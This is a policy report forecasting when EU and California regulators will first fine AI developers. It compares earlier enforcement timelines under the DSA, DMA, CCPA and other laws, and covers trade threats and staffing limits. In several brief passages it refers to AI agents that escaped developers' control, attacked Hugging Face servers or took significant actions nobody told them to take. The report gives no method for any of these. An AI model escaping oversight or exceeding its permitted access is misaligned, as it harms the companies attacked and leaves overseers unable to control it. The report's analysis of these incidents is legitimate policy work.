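Fines alone understate how quickly the Commission enforced the DSA. On 22 April 2024 it opened a case about TikTok Lite, an app that rewarded people for watching videos, and threatened to suspend the rewards with an interim measure. TikTok suspended them itself two days later, and in August it made a binding commitment to withdraw them from the EU. That was 105 days after the case opened and 16 months before the X fine.

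The AI Act's articles on models do not mention interim measures, so the AI Office would have to use its ordinary power to restrict or withdraw a model. But TikTok gave in to a threat before the Commission made a decision, and a developer about to release a model might do the same.

By the end of November 2026, the Commission had accepted binding commitments in four DSA cases and fined three companies. It accepted TikTok's commitment to improve its advertising archive on the same day it fined X, partly for problems with X's own archive. In the latest of the four cases, Meta agreed to let people report illegal content in two clicks instead of the usual 11 to 20, according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta bows to EU pressure, pledges two-click reporting of illegal content*.

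A company can still be fined after the Commission accepts its commitments. The Commission accepted commitments from AliExpress in June 2025, but on the same day it issued preliminary findings on other parts of the case, which led to the €550 million fine 13 months later.

The Commission had made 20 preliminary findings of DSA breaches by early December 2026, according to inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien*. It had fined only three companies, though many of the findings were recent and could still lead to fines. Critics call the Commission too hesitant. It replies that its decisions must stand up in court and that it wants better services, not penalties for their own sake.

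### The Grok investigation

In January 2026 the Commission opened a DSA investigation that deals directly with AI. Users of X had been able to ask its chatbot, Grok, to undress real people in photographs, including children. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, reports that this produced at least 23,000 sexualised images of children. She asks what the Commission could achieve against more disputed harms if it can't enforce the law in a case about child abuse images.

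More than ten months later, the Grok case had produced no published finding. That is not unusual, even for such a serious and well-documented harm. In the first cases against X, Temu, TikTok, AliExpress, Meta and a group of pornography sites, the Commission took between 7 and 18 months to get from formal proceedings to its first preliminary findings. The Grok case will exceed that range only if the Commission issues no preliminary findings by the end of July 2027.

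Some parts of a case can take much longer. *Meta faces fines as EU accuses it of failing to protect Facebook* (2026) reports that on 3 December 2026 the Commission accused Meta of doing too little about fraudulent advertisements, 31 months after it opened the investigation in April 2024. Meta will have several more months to reply before any decision.

OpenAI may soon face the same procedure. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT, which has 159 million monthly users in the EU, as a very large online search engine under the DSA. The extra duties normally begin about four months later, so from around the new year the Commission can use either the DSA or the AI Act against OpenAI. However, the DSA covers the service people use, not the testing of unreleased models.

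### Faster fines under the Digital Markets Act

The DMA applies to "gatekeepers", companies that control large platforms such as search engines and app stores. The first group had to comply by 7 March 2024, and the Commission opened proceedings against Apple, Meta and Google on 25 March. It could skip a long round of questions because the law had already required each company to report how it was complying.

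On 23 April 2025 the Commission fined Apple €500 million for stopping app developers from telling customers about cheaper offers elsewhere. It fined Meta €200 million for making Facebook and Instagram users either pay or let the company combine their personal data for advertising. Both decisions came 13 months after the proceedings opened, close to the DMA's 12-month target.

Google's case began on the same day but took 28 months. In July 2026 the Commission fined Google €460 million for favouring its own services in search results and €430 million for restricting app developers in its Play store. The two fines were the third set of penalties under the DMA, after Apple's and Meta's, according to Axios' *EU hits Google with $1 billion antitrust fine* (2026).

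The table compares all the companies that the Commission had fined under the two laws by early December 2026.

| Company and law | Proceedings opened | First preliminary findings | Fine | Months from opening to fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple (DMA) | March 2024 | June 2024 | €500 million, April 2025 | 13 |
| Meta (DMA) | March 2024 | July 2024 | €200 million, April 2025 | 13 |
| Temu (DSA) | October 2024 | July 2025 | €200 million, May 2026 | 19 |
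| X (DSA) | December 2023 | July 2024 | €120 million, December 2025 | 24 |
| Google (DMA) | March 2024 | March 2025 | €890 million, July 2026 | 28 |
| AliExpress (DSA) | March 2024 | June 2025 | €550 million, July 2026 | 28 |

The median time to a first sanction is about 21 months. Each company received preliminary findings more than nine months before it was fined. Model providers also receive preliminary findings under the AI Act, so a fine is unlikely to surprise them.

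Before it was fined, Google had begun testing a new layout for search results and had relaxed some of its rules for app developers, so the prospect of a penalty had some effect even though the process was slow. The European Commission's *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026) called the search changes "substantial progress towards compliance" but gave Google 60 days to comply fully or risk further penalties of up to 5 percent of its turnover. Google said it would appeal, according to *Google fined €890M in the first Digital Markets Act ruling on self-preferencing*.

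AI cases may take longer than the DMA's timeline suggests. The DMA bans specific conduct, such as preventing an app developer from advertising a lower price, and the Commission can see whether a company still does it. The AI Act's copyright and documentation duties are similarly concrete, but its safety duties are closer to the DSA's rules on risk. Every fine under those rules has come at least 19 months after formal proceedings opened.

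### California's first privacy settlement

The California Consumer Privacy Act gives residents rights over the data that companies collect about them. The Attorney General could enforce it from 1 July 2020, according to Proskauer. Almost 26 months later, on 24 August 2022, Attorney General Rob Bonta announced the first public case, a $1.2 million settlement with the cosmetics retailer Sephora.

Sephora had let advertising and analytics companies collect data about visitors to its website. The law counted this as a sale because Sephora got free or cheaper services in return. Bonta accused the company of not telling customers about the sale and of ignoring a browser setting that people use to refuse it (WilmerHale, *CA AG Announces First Public CCPA Enforcement Decision*, 2022). Sephora agreed to correct its privacy policy, honour the setting, change its contracts and report to Bonta's office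 on its progress (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2022).

The law allowed penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, or $7,500 if the violation was intentional, with no overall limit. At the lower rate, the $1.2 million settlement covers 480 violations, while Sephora's website must have had millions of visitors. Other retailers mainly learned from the settlement that a browser setting had legal force, which they could learn from a small penalty as well as a large one.

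The office was already pursuing cases in the 26 months before Sephora, but it had published only summaries that didn't name the companies, according to Jones Day's *California Attorney General Signals CCPA Enforcement Priorities in $1.2 Million Sephora Settlement* (2022). A company had 30 days to correct a violation after the office notified it, and Cooley reports that Sephora failed to do so. Many companies that received a notice probably fixed the problem and were never publicly named. SB 53 gives developers no such grace period, so Bonta could act sooner under it, and he has far fewer companies to watch.

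The next public settlement under the privacy law came in February 2024, 18 months after Sephora's, when the food delivery company DoorDash agreed to pay $375,000. In July 2025 the health website Healthline settled for $1.55 million. Bonta's office chose to announce agreed penalties and lists of changes rather than take these companies to trial.

Bonta departed from that practice when he sued OpenAI without a settlement in place. He may still reach one, but he has already taken on more risk than he did with Sephora. The privacy cases are therefore a better guide to how he might treat a developer that publishes a poor safety framework than to how he responds to a public emergency.

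### A bank regulator and a small fine for silence

The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) penalised a major bank about a year after opening in July 2011. Congress had created it after the 2008 financial crisis to protect customers of banks and other lenders. On 18 July 2012 it ordered Capital One to refund about $140 million to two million customers and pay a $25 million penalty, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2012). The bank's call centres had pressured or misled people into buying extras such as credit monitoring when they phoned to activate a new card.

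The refunds made the action much more expensive than the penalty alone. A second bank regulator acted at the same time, bringing the total to $210 million in fines and refunds, according to CNNMoney's *Capital One to pay $210 million in fines, consumer refunds* (2012). That was a little over 1 percent of Capital One's revenue for the previous year. An AI developer whose agents break into other companies' servers may have no comparable customers to refund, so a regulator would have to rely more on the fine or an order.

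The CFPB was quick partly because it already had access to Capital One. It said the case came from one of its examinations, which let staff inspect a large bank's records without first suspecting a particular violation. The AI Office has no comparable access to OpenAI. Capital One's decision to settle also shortened the case.

Ofcom was quicker still, but its first targets were small. The first rules it could enforce under the Online Safety Act, on illegal content, took effect in March 2025. In April it asked the message board 4chan for its risk assessment, and later for the site's worldwide revenue. 4chan answered neither request, and on 13 October Ofcom fined it £20,000, about 0.1 percent of the £18 million limit. BetaNews' *UK regulators hit 4chan with paltry fine for failure to comply* contrasted the fine with Ofcom's initial threats.

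*4chan fined $26K for refusing to assess risks* (Belanger, 2025) reported that 4chan and another forum, Kiwi Farms, had already sued Ofcom in the United States in August. A £20,000 fine was unlikely to change the mind of a company that rejects the regulator's authority. It may have had more influence on companies that want to keep doing business in Britain, because it showed that Ofcom would fine an unresponsive company within six months of a first request.

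Ofcom's next four fines went to AVS, Itai, Im.ge and Kick, which was fined £800,000, according to Slaughter and May. None of the first five companies it fined was a major technology firm. By October 2025 Ofcom had opened 21 investigations covering 69 sites and apps (Ofcom, 2025), and some sites had blocked British users. Its investigation of X over Grok, which began in early 2026, is a much better test of whether it will confront a powerful company.

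### What the first sanctions have in common

Under several of these laws, the first sanction was for a breach of transparency or procedure. The Commission fined X for poor transparency before reaching any conclusion about violent content. Ofcom fined 4chan for ignoring its questions, and Ireland's first fine on a large technology company was against Twitter, for reporting a data breach late. The Commission punished Temu for a poor risk assessment before accusing it of failing to reduce the risks.

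The Commission opened both parts of the X case on the same day and finished the easier part first, so an early procedural sanction does not necessarily mean that an authority cared more about procedure. Likewise, if the first fine under the AI Act is for a missing summary of training data, that will not mean the Commission has dropped its questions about escaped agents.

Not every first sanction was for a procedural failure. The Apple and Meta fines and the CFPB's action against Capital One punished the companies' main conduct. Sephora's settlement covered both poor disclosure and a failure to honour customers' choices. Regulators seem to start with procedure when the rest of the law depends on judgments about risk, as the AI Act's safety duties and most of SB 53 do.

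The first fines were also far below the legal maximum wherever that can be calculated, except possibly X's. Apple, Meta and, in France, Google each paid about 1 percent of the limit. The later fines on Temu and AliExpress were closer to 7 percent, if the limit is based on their parent groups' turnover. For a model provider with a turnover of €20 billion, the same percentages of the AI Act's limit would be €6 million and €42 million.

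A fine far below the statutory maximum does not prove that a regulator is timid, because the maximum has to cover the worst imaginable breach by a company that lied about it for years. But if the AI Office sets fines as the Commission usually has, a company that estimates its risk from the maximum will overestimate it by a factor of about 14 to 100.

The Commission took 27 months to issue its first DSA fine, then issued two more in less than eight months, each larger than the last. The faster pace was partly chance, since it had opened all three cases by October 2024. It had also settled questions about evidence and procedure in the first case and did not have to settle them again. Some of that experience should help the AI Office, which is part of the Commission and also answers to Virkkunen.

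### How far such a small sample can be trusted

For first fines on a major company, the table gives intervals of 8, 12, 14, 26 and 27 months, with a median of 14. Using Ireland instead of France as the example for GDPR would also be reasonable, but it would change the 8 to 31 and almost double the median, to 26.

The length of the wait also depends on the starting date. The DMA came into force in November 2022, as JURIST's *European Commission fines Google $1 billion over breaches of Digital Markets Act* (2026) notes. Counting from then, the fines on Apple and Meta took almost 30 months instead of 14. The AI Act has a similar gap, because model providers' duties applied a year before the Commission could enforce them. The later date is fairer for judging the AI Office, but the earlier one better measures how long a company could break the rules without being fined.

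The five intervals leave wide uncertainty about how long the AI Act's first major fine will take, even on the generous assumption that all six intervals come from the same random process. On that assumption, the AI Act is equally likely to take any of the six places in a ranking from fastest to slowest. That gives a one-in-six chance of a fine in under 8 months, a one-in-six chance of a wait of more than 27 months, and a two-in-three chance of something in between.

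The real uncertainty is greater because the cases are not independent. The Commission handled the DSA and DMA cases in the same years and under the same political pressures, so they are closer to one and a half observations than to two. The CFPB is in the comparison partly because its first case is well known, and that is partly because the case was fast and large. Without the CFPB, the median rises from 14 months to 20 across the remaining four cases.

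The most serious bias comes from laws that never led to a fine, which tend to drop out of comparisons because they have no interval to record and attract little research. Ofcom's row shows the same problem on a small scale. None of its first five fines was on a major company, and leaving it out of the calculation makes regulators look quicker to confront large companies than they are. The intervals measure how long a first fine takes when one comes, but not how often an authority with new powers never imposes one.

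## Staff, trade pressure and legal challenges

Regulators enforcing the earlier laws first fined a major company eight to 31 months after gaining the power to do so. The AI Office could take closer to 31 months because it has a small staff and the US government threatens tariffs when the EU fines American companies. California doesn't face this tariff threat, but a court or Congress could weaken SB 53 before the state first enforces it. However, the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic have made it harder for either authority to justify doing nothing.

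### How many people the AI Office has

In July 2026 the AI Office had 145 staff in six teams, a Commission official told Soares. Only about half worked in the two teams most relevant to enforcement against model providers, regulation and compliance (34 people) and AI safety (38). Other counts of the technical staff are close to the AI safety figure. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, gave 36 for the unit that evaluates models, and Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, cited a New York Times figure of about 40 for the safety unit in late September.

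The two teams supervise more than 30 providers, judging by the number of copyright requests given in Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, so they have at most 2.4 people per provider.

How the Office divides its staff matters more than the average. Checking whether a small developer has published a summary of its training data might take one official a few days, while a case about whether OpenAI properly assessed the risks of its models could occupy a dozen lawyers and engineers for more than a year. If so, the two teams could probably manage only two or three such cases at once, since they also have to write guidance, answer providers' questions and read incident reports. Touzet advised concentrating on the most capable developers because she counted only about 35 people working on enforcement.

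The Commission has proposed 38 more posts for the Office's new enforcement tasks, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. If all 38 went to the two teams, the teams would grow by about half. But the Office would have to compete for recruits with AI companies, which can pay far more, and new staff would probably help more with its second or third case than with its first.

It also has some outside help. Mätzler notes that it has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing. According to Uuk, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who has long studied catastrophic risks from AI, chairs its scientific panel, and Nicolas Moës is vice-chair. Moës has worked for The Future Society, one of the groups that called in November for the Commission to use its full powers. The panel can't open a case, but if it sent the Commission a qualified alert about a model, officials would have to explain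 any decision to ignore the alert.

METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack suggests that the Office could learn what happened in an incident even with few staff. Three researchers established a good deal in six days because OpenAI gave them access and AI agents read most of the transcripts. Proving negligence to a court takes far more work, so the staff shortage is likely to slow cases about risk assessment much more than cases about missing documents. Even with the shortage, the Commission sent its first requests within 22 days.

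### California's new specialists

*California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* (Cease, Weaver and colleagues, November 2025) reported that Bonta planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists" to help enforce the state's new AI laws. In 2026 he told Reuters that his office would build up its own expertise through a programme for AI oversight, accountability and regulation, according to the Romanian news agency Mediafax.

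A few specialists would accomplish more in Sacramento than in Brussels, because probably fewer than a dozen companies meet SB 53's definition of a large frontier developer, and Bonta doesn't have to supervise them continuously or evaluate their models. He can also hire expert witnesses for a trial. But the lawsuit against OpenAI will take up much of the time of anyone in his office who understands how AI agents work. A complaint about another company's safety framework may have to wait, especially if it is as technical as the one about GPT-5.3-Codex.

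In the same interview, Bonta discussed his investigation of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, over sexualised images made by its chatbot Grok. He said a company isn't forgiven for what it did just because it stopped. If he applies that view to OpenAI, the safeguards it adopted in August will not persuade him to drop the case, regardless of how a judge views them.

### American threats over European fines

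The Trump administration argues that EU digital law singles out American companies. Its preferred tool is Section 301 of the US Trade Act of 1974, which lets the US Trade Representative investigate unfair foreign practices and impose tariffs in response. Section 301 became more important in February 2026, when the US Supreme Court struck down the broader tariffs that Trump had imposed under an emergency law.

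Trump threatened a Section 301 investigation in September 2025 after the Commission fined Google about $3.5 billion over its advertising technology (The Washington Times, 2025). His administration has also threatened fees or restrictions on companies including Siemens and Accenture, according to Bloomberg.

The sharpest threat followed the €890 million fine on Google in July 2026. Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said the fine created uncertainty for the EU-US trade deal (Euronews, *Google fine 'creates uncertainty' for EU-US trade deal, USTR says*, 2026). A day later, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and announced an investigation (CBS News, *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices*, 2026). He promised that the penalties would be "entirely reversed" and that a "substantial TARIFF" would follow.

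Trump may not carry out this threat. Mason notes in *Trump threatens fresh EU tariffs after $1 billion Google antitrust fine* that a new investigation would take months, and that Trump has carried out some of his tariff threats but retreated from others. In early August the trade office had not yet formally opened the investigation, although one of its officials expected it to do so soon, according to a Politico report relayed by the Greek site Zougla.

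The tariffs the office did propose, on 25 November, rest on a different complaint. USTR (2026) found that 14 economies had too much factory capacity and that this harmed American commerce. According to National Law Review's *Tariff-ied!*, the EU would face a tariff of up to 15 percent, or 20 percent if Washington judged its commitments unsatisfactory, and hearings begin on 25 January 2027. The complaint does not involve digital law, but the choice between the two rates gives Washington leverage while the Commission may be deciding how to treat OpenAI.

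This worries Brussels because a tariff could cost far more than a fine would bring in. The EU exports roughly €500 billion of goods to the United States each year, so an extra five percentage points of tariff on all of these goods could cost up to €25 billion a year, part of which American importers would pay. If fining an American AI developer raised the chance of such a tariff lasting one year by only two percentage points, the expected cost would be €500 million. By comparison, a fine set at 1 percent of the legal limit for a company with a turnover of €20 billion would bring in €6 million.

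The Commission keeps fining American companies, although on those figures it never would. A possible reason, based on Kreps and Wilson's chain-store model, is that if the Commission dropped one case after a threat, it could expect a threat in every later case.

### Whether the threats have worked

The table sets American moves against the Commission's next important step towards an American company.

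| American move | What the Commission did next |
|---|---|
| September 2025: Trump threatens a trade investigation | Fined X €120 million in December 2025 |
| April 2026: Greer confirms talks with the Commission about the DMA | Fined Google €890 million in July 2026 |
| July 2026: Trump announces an investigation and promises a tariff | Sent the first AI requests in August and designated ChatGPT under the DSA |
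| September 2026: the US Justice Department backs X in court | Sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions in November |
| November 2026: the trade office proposes new tariffs on EU goods | Accused Meta in December of doing too little about fraudulent advertisements |

The Commission has taken only low-stakes steps against American companies since July, but that is not necessarily a sign of caution. Its fines on them under the DSA and DMA came in April 2025, December 2025 and July 2026, seven or eight months apart, so four months without one is not unusual.

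Anthony Whelan, who heads the Commission's competition department, denied in September that geopolitical pressure was holding back cases. He told the Financial Times that he had no drawer full of indefinitely postponed cases, according to the Russian news agency Prime. An official in his position would almost certainly deny this either way, so the Commission's record is better evidence.

There are some signs that trade pressure has delayed enforcement. In September 2025, press reports said that the EU's trade commissioner had held up a Commission fine against Google over advertising technology. The Commission issued the fine a few days later. The DMA case against Google took 28 months instead of the intended 12, and during that time the Commission began talking to Washington about the DMA. Greer said in April 2026 that such discussions were happening "really for the first time ever", according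 to ITIF's *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies* (2026), a think tank's argument for more pressure. However, the case against AliExpress, a Chinese company that no American president was defending, also took 28 months, so US pressure may not explain the length of the Google case.

The size of the fines does not show that trade threats led regulators to treat American companies more leniently. Apple and Meta each paid about 1 percent of the legal maximum, while the Chinese marketplaces Temu and AliExpress paid about 7 percent, but the fines were for different conduct under different laws. France's 2019 fine on Google, which came before any of these threats, was also about 1 percent of the maximum.

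American pressure has had a clearer effect on European tax policy. The Commission wants more revenue from American technology companies but is looking for a levy that would not single them out, according to a Financial Times report relayed by The Insider. Officials doubted that a purely digital tax could win enough support, because governments feared retaliation. In late June Trump had threatened 100 percent tariffs on any European country that introduced one. The United States could block a new EU levy by deterring a single government, because all 27 member states must consent to it, whereas the Commission can fine a company without their approval.

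The threats therefore seem more likely to delay an AI decision by weeks than to prevent it. They may also affect which decision comes first. According to Arab48, Chinese companies received some of the August requests. Fining one of them for a missing document would carry no risk of American tariffs, but OpenAI would learn very little from it. Against an American developer, the Commission could choose binding commitments instead of a billion-dollar fine that Trump would object to.

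In September the US Justice Department also applied to support X's attempt to have the EU's General Court annul its €120 million fine, according to Boston 25 News' *EU vows to defend its stand against X*. The department argued that the Commission was trying to reach American companies outside its jurisdiction. Regnier, the Commission's spokesman, replied that the Commission had plenty of evidence and was ready to defend the fine. An American developer could make the jurisdiction argument more forcefully about a test on its own computers in the United States than X can about a website that millions of Europeans use.

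### Federal attempts to override California

In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. In it, he directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge the laws in court, threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states that kept laws the administration considered burdensome, and asked for a proposed national law that would override state laws.

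An executive order cannot cancel a state statute, so the administration has to persuade a judge that the statute conflicts with federal law or the Constitution, or persuade Congress to override it. SB 53 was still in force in early December 2026. The order may mainly make enforcement riskier, because a penalty under SB 53 would give the task force a specific case to challenge. Bonta's lawsuit against OpenAI would be much harder for the task force to challenge because it relies on general law.

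Congress had already refused to override state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill, and supporters failed to get a similar measure into that year's defence bill. The November 2026 elections made an override less likely. Democrats won both chambers, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres, according to a Financial Times report summarised by Uuk. The new Congress meets in January 2027.

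A Democratic Congress might still override SB 53 as part of a bargain. Large developers would like one national rule instead of separate ones in California, New York and Illinois, and some Democrats might accept that in exchange for stricter safety duties. Such a law would take months to pass and need Trump's signature. Until then, a company that expected it could delay spending on SB 53 compliance.

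California also held elections for governor and attorney general in November, for terms that begin on 4 January 2027. Gavin Newsom, who signed SB 53, had reached his term limit. The next governor can sign or veto amendments to the law, but the attorney general decides whom the state sues. The state's lawsuit against OpenAI can continue under a new attorney general, but whoever holds the office can settle it or add a claim under SB 53.

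### xAI's challenge to California's training-data law

The most direct legal threat to SB 53's publication duties is xAI's federal lawsuit to block another California statute, AB 2013, which requires developers to publish a high-level summary of the data they used to train their AI systems. AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026, the same day as SB 53. Sokhansanj (2026) explains xAI's two arguments in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*.

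One of xAI's arguments is that the law takes its property without compensation, which the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids. The Supreme Court has held that trade secrets can count as property, and xAI says its choice of training data is a trade secret that publication would destroy. Its case is somewhat stronger because the law covers models released as far back as January 2022, when a developer could reasonably have expected to keep such information private. But the law does not specify how detailed a summary must be, and OpenAI and Anthropic have published very general ones. If California accepts those, xAI will struggle to show that the law requires it to reveal anything valuable.

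xAI's other argument is that the law violates the First Amendment by forcing it to speak. Under *Zauderer*, a Supreme Court case about advertising by lawyers, the government has wide freedom to make companies disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information. xAI wants courts to confine that rule to disclosures that prevent deceptive advertising, or at most to speech that offers something for sale. Sokhansanj considers the company's claims weak overall but notes that this area of law is unsettled, and that the arguments seem to be written for the appeals courts.

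The trial court refused to suspend the law while the case continues, but that does not settle whether the law is constitutional. xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and several other western states, and the appeal was pending in July, according to Open Markets Institute (2026), an advocacy group that joined a brief supporting California.

If xAI won on trade secrets, SB 53 would probably remain largely intact, because it lets developers redact trade secrets from what they publish and covers documents they wrote knowing the law existed.

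A win for xAI on free speech grounds would be much more serious for SB 53, because it may be harder to defend than AB 2013. A frontier AI framework sets out a company's opinions about which dangers are serious and how much protection is enough, while a list of data sources is factual. A developer could add that the subject is controversial, since Trump has dismissed AI's existential risks as a "hoax". In 2024 the Ninth Circuit blocked parts of two California laws on similar grounds. One required social media companies to report how they handled categories such as hate speech, and the other required online businesses to assess how their services might harm children.

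California can answer that SB 53 requires a developer only to publish its plan for catastrophic risk and follow it, not to hold a particular view of that risk. The state could defend the private reports to its Office of Emergency Services separately, because they do not force a company to say anything to the public.

If the courts struck down the publication duties, Bonta could still sue over false statements, because the First Amendment does not protect a business that deceives its customers. But developers could then make fewer statements. The Midas Project compared OpenAI's published framework with its system card, which nobody could do for a company that published neither. Until the appeals court rules, Bonta has another reason to keep relying on older law.

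### What pushes the authorities to act

The Commission now faces pressure from political allies as well as from campaigners. Axel Voss, a German conservative from von der Leyen's party, said in the autumn that enforcement of the AI Act was not at the level he would like and that the Commission's working methods did not suit such a fast-moving technology. Uuk reports that Virkkunen expects more incidents like the one at Hugging Face. If she is right, the Commission will soon have a case that falls clearly after 2 August 2026, and it will find it harder to blame a slow response on the problem being new.

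American states are competing to act. On 23 October Texas sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over the safety of ChatGPT, nine days after eight other states did, according to Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026). Texas has a Republican attorney general, so OpenAI cannot treat the lawsuits as a Democratic campaign.

Two days before Texas sued, a New Mexico court ordered Meta to pay $25 billion in civil penalties for deceptive statements about users' privacy and other matters. The penalty is roughly a tenth of Meta's annual revenue, more than three times the share the AI Act allows. The court imposed it under a general consumer law, in a state with about one-twentieth of California's population. Meta will appeal, and the penalty may shrink a great deal. But the court had to count an enormous number of violations to reach that sum,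 which makes the highest figure in the table of possible penalties against OpenAI seem less far-fetched.

Even the Trump administration has asked developers for more openness about incidents. On 9 October its Super Intelligence Force, a White House group, called on AI companies to disclose incidents immediately and repair any harm. A week later three federal agencies published ten voluntary practices for responding when an agent in training or testing takes significant actions nobody told it to take. If a company ignored them, a plaintiff could cite them in a lawsuit as evidence of what a careful developer does. The practices also make it awkward for the US government to object when EU regulators ask OpenAI how many such incidents it has had.

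Most of the evidence so far has come from companies' own disclosures. If companies stopped disclosing for fear of lawsuits, regulators with small staffs would find that evidence hard to replace.

OpenAI's request that California strengthen SB 53 should help the state too. A company that has asked legislators to require monitoring during training and evaluation can't easily tell a judge that such monitoring is unreasonable. But the request could slow enforcement if legislators reopen the law in 2027, because the Attorney General may wait for clearer wording before bringing the first case under it.

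## A forecast of the next decisions and what each would teach companies

The Commission probably won't fine a model provider in its first year of enforcement, and the chance that it fines one by the end of 2028 is slightly less than even. California is unlikely to collect a penalty under SB 53 itself by the end of 2027, though its case against OpenAI could well lead to a ruling or a settlement by then.

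The table gives this report's own probability estimates as of early December 2026. The ranges show roughly how much the estimates would change under other defensible assumptions.

| Event | Deadline | Estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission opens proceedings towards a fine against a named provider | 2 August 2027 | 40% | 25–55% |
| Commission announces a formal evaluation of a named provider's model, or an order against the provider | 2 August 2027 | 30% | 15–45% |
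| First fine under Article 101 | 2 August 2027 | 5% | 2–10% |
| First fine under Article 101 | 31 December 2028 | 45% | 30–60% |
| That fine, if it comes, is for a procedural breach | 31 December 2028 | 70% | 55–85% |
| That fine, if it comes, is under a tenth of the legal maximum | 31 December 2028 | 75% | 60–90% |
| First penalty under SB 53 itself | 31 December 2027 | 10% | 4–20% |
| Ruling on whether California's claims against OpenAI can proceed | 31 December 2027 | 70% | 55–85% |
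| Settlement of that case | 31 December 2027 | 30% | 15–45% |

### A starting point from earlier regulators

The six regimes compared earlier give a rough starting point. The table below shows how many had reached each stage after one, two and three years. It counts GDPR twice, once using France and once using Ireland, because the choice of country changes the result so much.

| Stage | By 12 months | By 24 months | By 36 months |
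|---|---|---|---|
| Publicly opened proceedings | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Fined a major company (France for GDPR) | 2 of 6 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Fined a major company (Ireland for GDPR) | 1 of 6 | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

The later columns for fines omit Ofcom because it has had its powers for only 21 months. Only the two American regimes never publicly opened proceedings, and in each the first announcement was the settlement.

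After fines in five out of five cases, the estimated chance of a fine in the next case is 86 percent rather than 100 percent. This estimate uses Laplace's rule of succession, a standard correction for small samples that adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the count, making it six out of seven.

With that correction, the chance of a major fine within 12 months is 38 percent using France and 25 percent using Ireland, an average of 31 percent. The end of 2028 is 29 months after the Commission's powers began. Within 29 months, all five regimes had fined a major company if France represents GDPR, but only four had if Ireland does. The corrected chances of a major fine by the end of 2028 are therefore 86 and 71 percent, an average of 79 percent. For publicly opened proceedings, the nearest equivalent to a formal evaluation, the correction changes four out of six to 63 percent.

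### Adjusting for the AI Office's situation

The adjustments below apply to odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not, so a probability of 80 percent means odds of 4. Each factor multiplies the odds, and the last row gives the result as a probability.

| Step | Evaluation or order by August 2027 | Fine by August 2027 | Fine by end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
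| Starting probability | 63% | 31% | 79% |
| Starting odds | 1.67 | 0.45 | 3.67 |
| No proceedings after four months | × 0.6 | × 0.125 | × 0.4 |
| Small staff | × 0.7 | × 0.7 | × 0.7 |
| American trade threats | × 0.9 | × 0.9 | × 0.9 |
| Public incidents and political pressure | × 1.5 | × 1.5 | × 1.5 |
| Commission may not announce it | × 0.5 | – | – |
| Adjusted odds | 0.47 | 0.05 | 1.39 |
| Adjusted probability | 32% | 5% | 58% |

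The lack of proceedings matters most, because the Commission has never issued a fine under the DSA or the DMA less than 13 months after opening proceedings, and only eight months remain before August 2027. An ordinary case cannot finish by then, though one could finish by the end of 2028 if the Commission opened proceedings soon.

The law would allow a much faster fine. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets the procedure for fining model providers, requires the European Commission to give a provider only 21 days to answer its preliminary findings and limits the written reply to 50 pages, excluding annexes. The Commission could therefore fine a provider for a plainly false answer within a few months. In May 2017, five months after formally accusing Facebook, it fined the company €110 million under merger law for giving misleading information about its purchase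 of WhatsApp. The possibility of a similarly fast fine accounts for most of the 5 percent.

The factor for staff reflects how few difficult cases the AI Office could run at once. In *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, Christoph (2026) considers the DSA the closest precedent for the Office but points out that the DSA team was larger and had years of experience from competition cases. The factor for trade threats is small because such threats seem to have delayed the Commission by weeks at most.

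Public incidents, by contrast, make a fine more likely, and they no longer involve only OpenAI and Anthropic. In October Virkkunen told the scientific panel about agents that had also escaped the control of Google DeepMind, Meta and independent evaluators, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. The size of this effect is a guess. Without it, the probability of a fine by the end of 2028 would be 48 percent, and doubling the effect would give 73 percent.

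The estimate for evaluations is reduced further because the Commission does not have to announce one. It could start one by ordering a provider to grant access to a model, and outsiders might not learn of it for months.

The table omits two other corrections because they roughly cancel out. Comparisons tend to leave out laws that never led to a fine, which makes the starting figures too high. But those figures count only fines on major companies, which makes them too low, since a fine on a small provider would also count in the forecast.

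### A second estimate for the end of 2028

Estimating from the stages of a case gives a lower figure. Suppose there is a 25 percent chance that the Commission opens its first fine proceedings by the end of March 2027, another 25 percent chance for April to September, and a 10 percent chance for the last three months of the year.

The six companies fined under the DSA and DMA waited 13, 13, 19, 24, 28 and 28 months after proceedings opened. A case opened in mid-February would have over 22 months left, enough for three of the six. One opened in July or November would have time only if it moved as fast as the quickest two. The chance of a fine by the end of 2028 is then:

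(0.25 × 3/6) + (0.25 × 2/6) + (0.10 × 2/6) = 0.24

Simple cases, such as an ignored request or a missing document, could move faster than any case under the DSA, so they might add another 13 percentage points. This brings the second method, which relies on the Commission's own cases, to 37 percent, compared with 58 percent from the first. The estimate of 45 percent is between the two, slightly closer to the second.

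The main difference between the two methods is whether the late start matters. The AI Office may be gathering evidence now that will shorten its proceedings later, in which case the lower figure is too pessimistic.

### What the first European fine would probably punish

The first fines under the DSA and the UK's Online Safety Act punished failures of transparency or procedure, and the first fine under Article 101 of the AI Act is more likely to do the same than to punish careless safety work. Providers that have published no training-data summary are obvious candidates.

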